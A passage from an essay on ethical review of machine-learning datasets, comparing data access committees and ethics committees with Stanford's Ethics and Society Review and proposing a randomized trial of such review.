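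Data access committees have more power, because a company that wants hospital records has to accept the hospital's terms, but that power depends on the rules the committees work under. The European Union is setting up a European Health Data Space, in which national bodies will oversee the reuse of patients' records. WHO reports criticism that these bodies may have little power to refuse requests, since the rules allow reuse "almost by default". No committee controls access to photographs on the open web, so only the law really constrains companies that scrape faces.

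### The case against copying ethics committees

People who want ethical review for datasets often take ethics committees as their model, but committees may be a bad one. WHO complains of overworked volunteers, conflicting decisions and box-ticking, and each complaint also appears in Ada Lovelace Institute or Dawson and colleagues. Ada Lovelace Institute adds that reviews by several committees can delay a project, and that researchers tend to see committees as enforcing compliance. The committees' principles come from medicine, where a doctor deals directly with a patient, and are hard to apply to a million strangers' photographs.

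It is also hard to show how well ethics committees work. Morton (2021), in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, notes that few researchers have looked closely at how reviewers reach decisions. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* calls on committees to test how they add value, and to include the views of researchers and sponsors. If committees that many countries have used for decades still need to show their value, the machine-learning community should hesitate before building a similar system.

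The most valuable feature of ethics committees, and one worth keeping, is their power to stop a project before anyone collects data. Neither a conference nor an archivists' panel has that power. The committees' weaknesses come mostly from unpaid work, narrow legal definitions and paperwork, which a new body need not copy. Because no regulation governs the ESR, its staff could rewrite the form when applicants found it vague. They also answer applicants in conversation, which the applicants seem to have appreciated.

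The time that reviews take is a harder problem. David Magnus, one of the ESR's founders, says in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000. If two panellists each spent an hour on every one of 4,000 proposals, the reading would take 8,000 hours, or about 4.4 person-years. A national funder could pay for that time, but it probably could not expect professors to volunteer it. Stanford HAI suggests that the US National Science Foundation add one or two people with the right expertise to its existing review panels, which may take less time than setting up a separate process.

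Funders should test such a review before expanding it. They could randomly assign dataset projects to receive the review or not, and after two years ask assessors who don't know which projects had it to compare the results. Suppose 17% of teams would improve their consent, pay or access arrangements without the review, and 34% would with it. A trial would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The ESR took more than four years to review 160 proposals, not all of which involved new datasets, so the trial would have to be run by a national funder or by several universities together.
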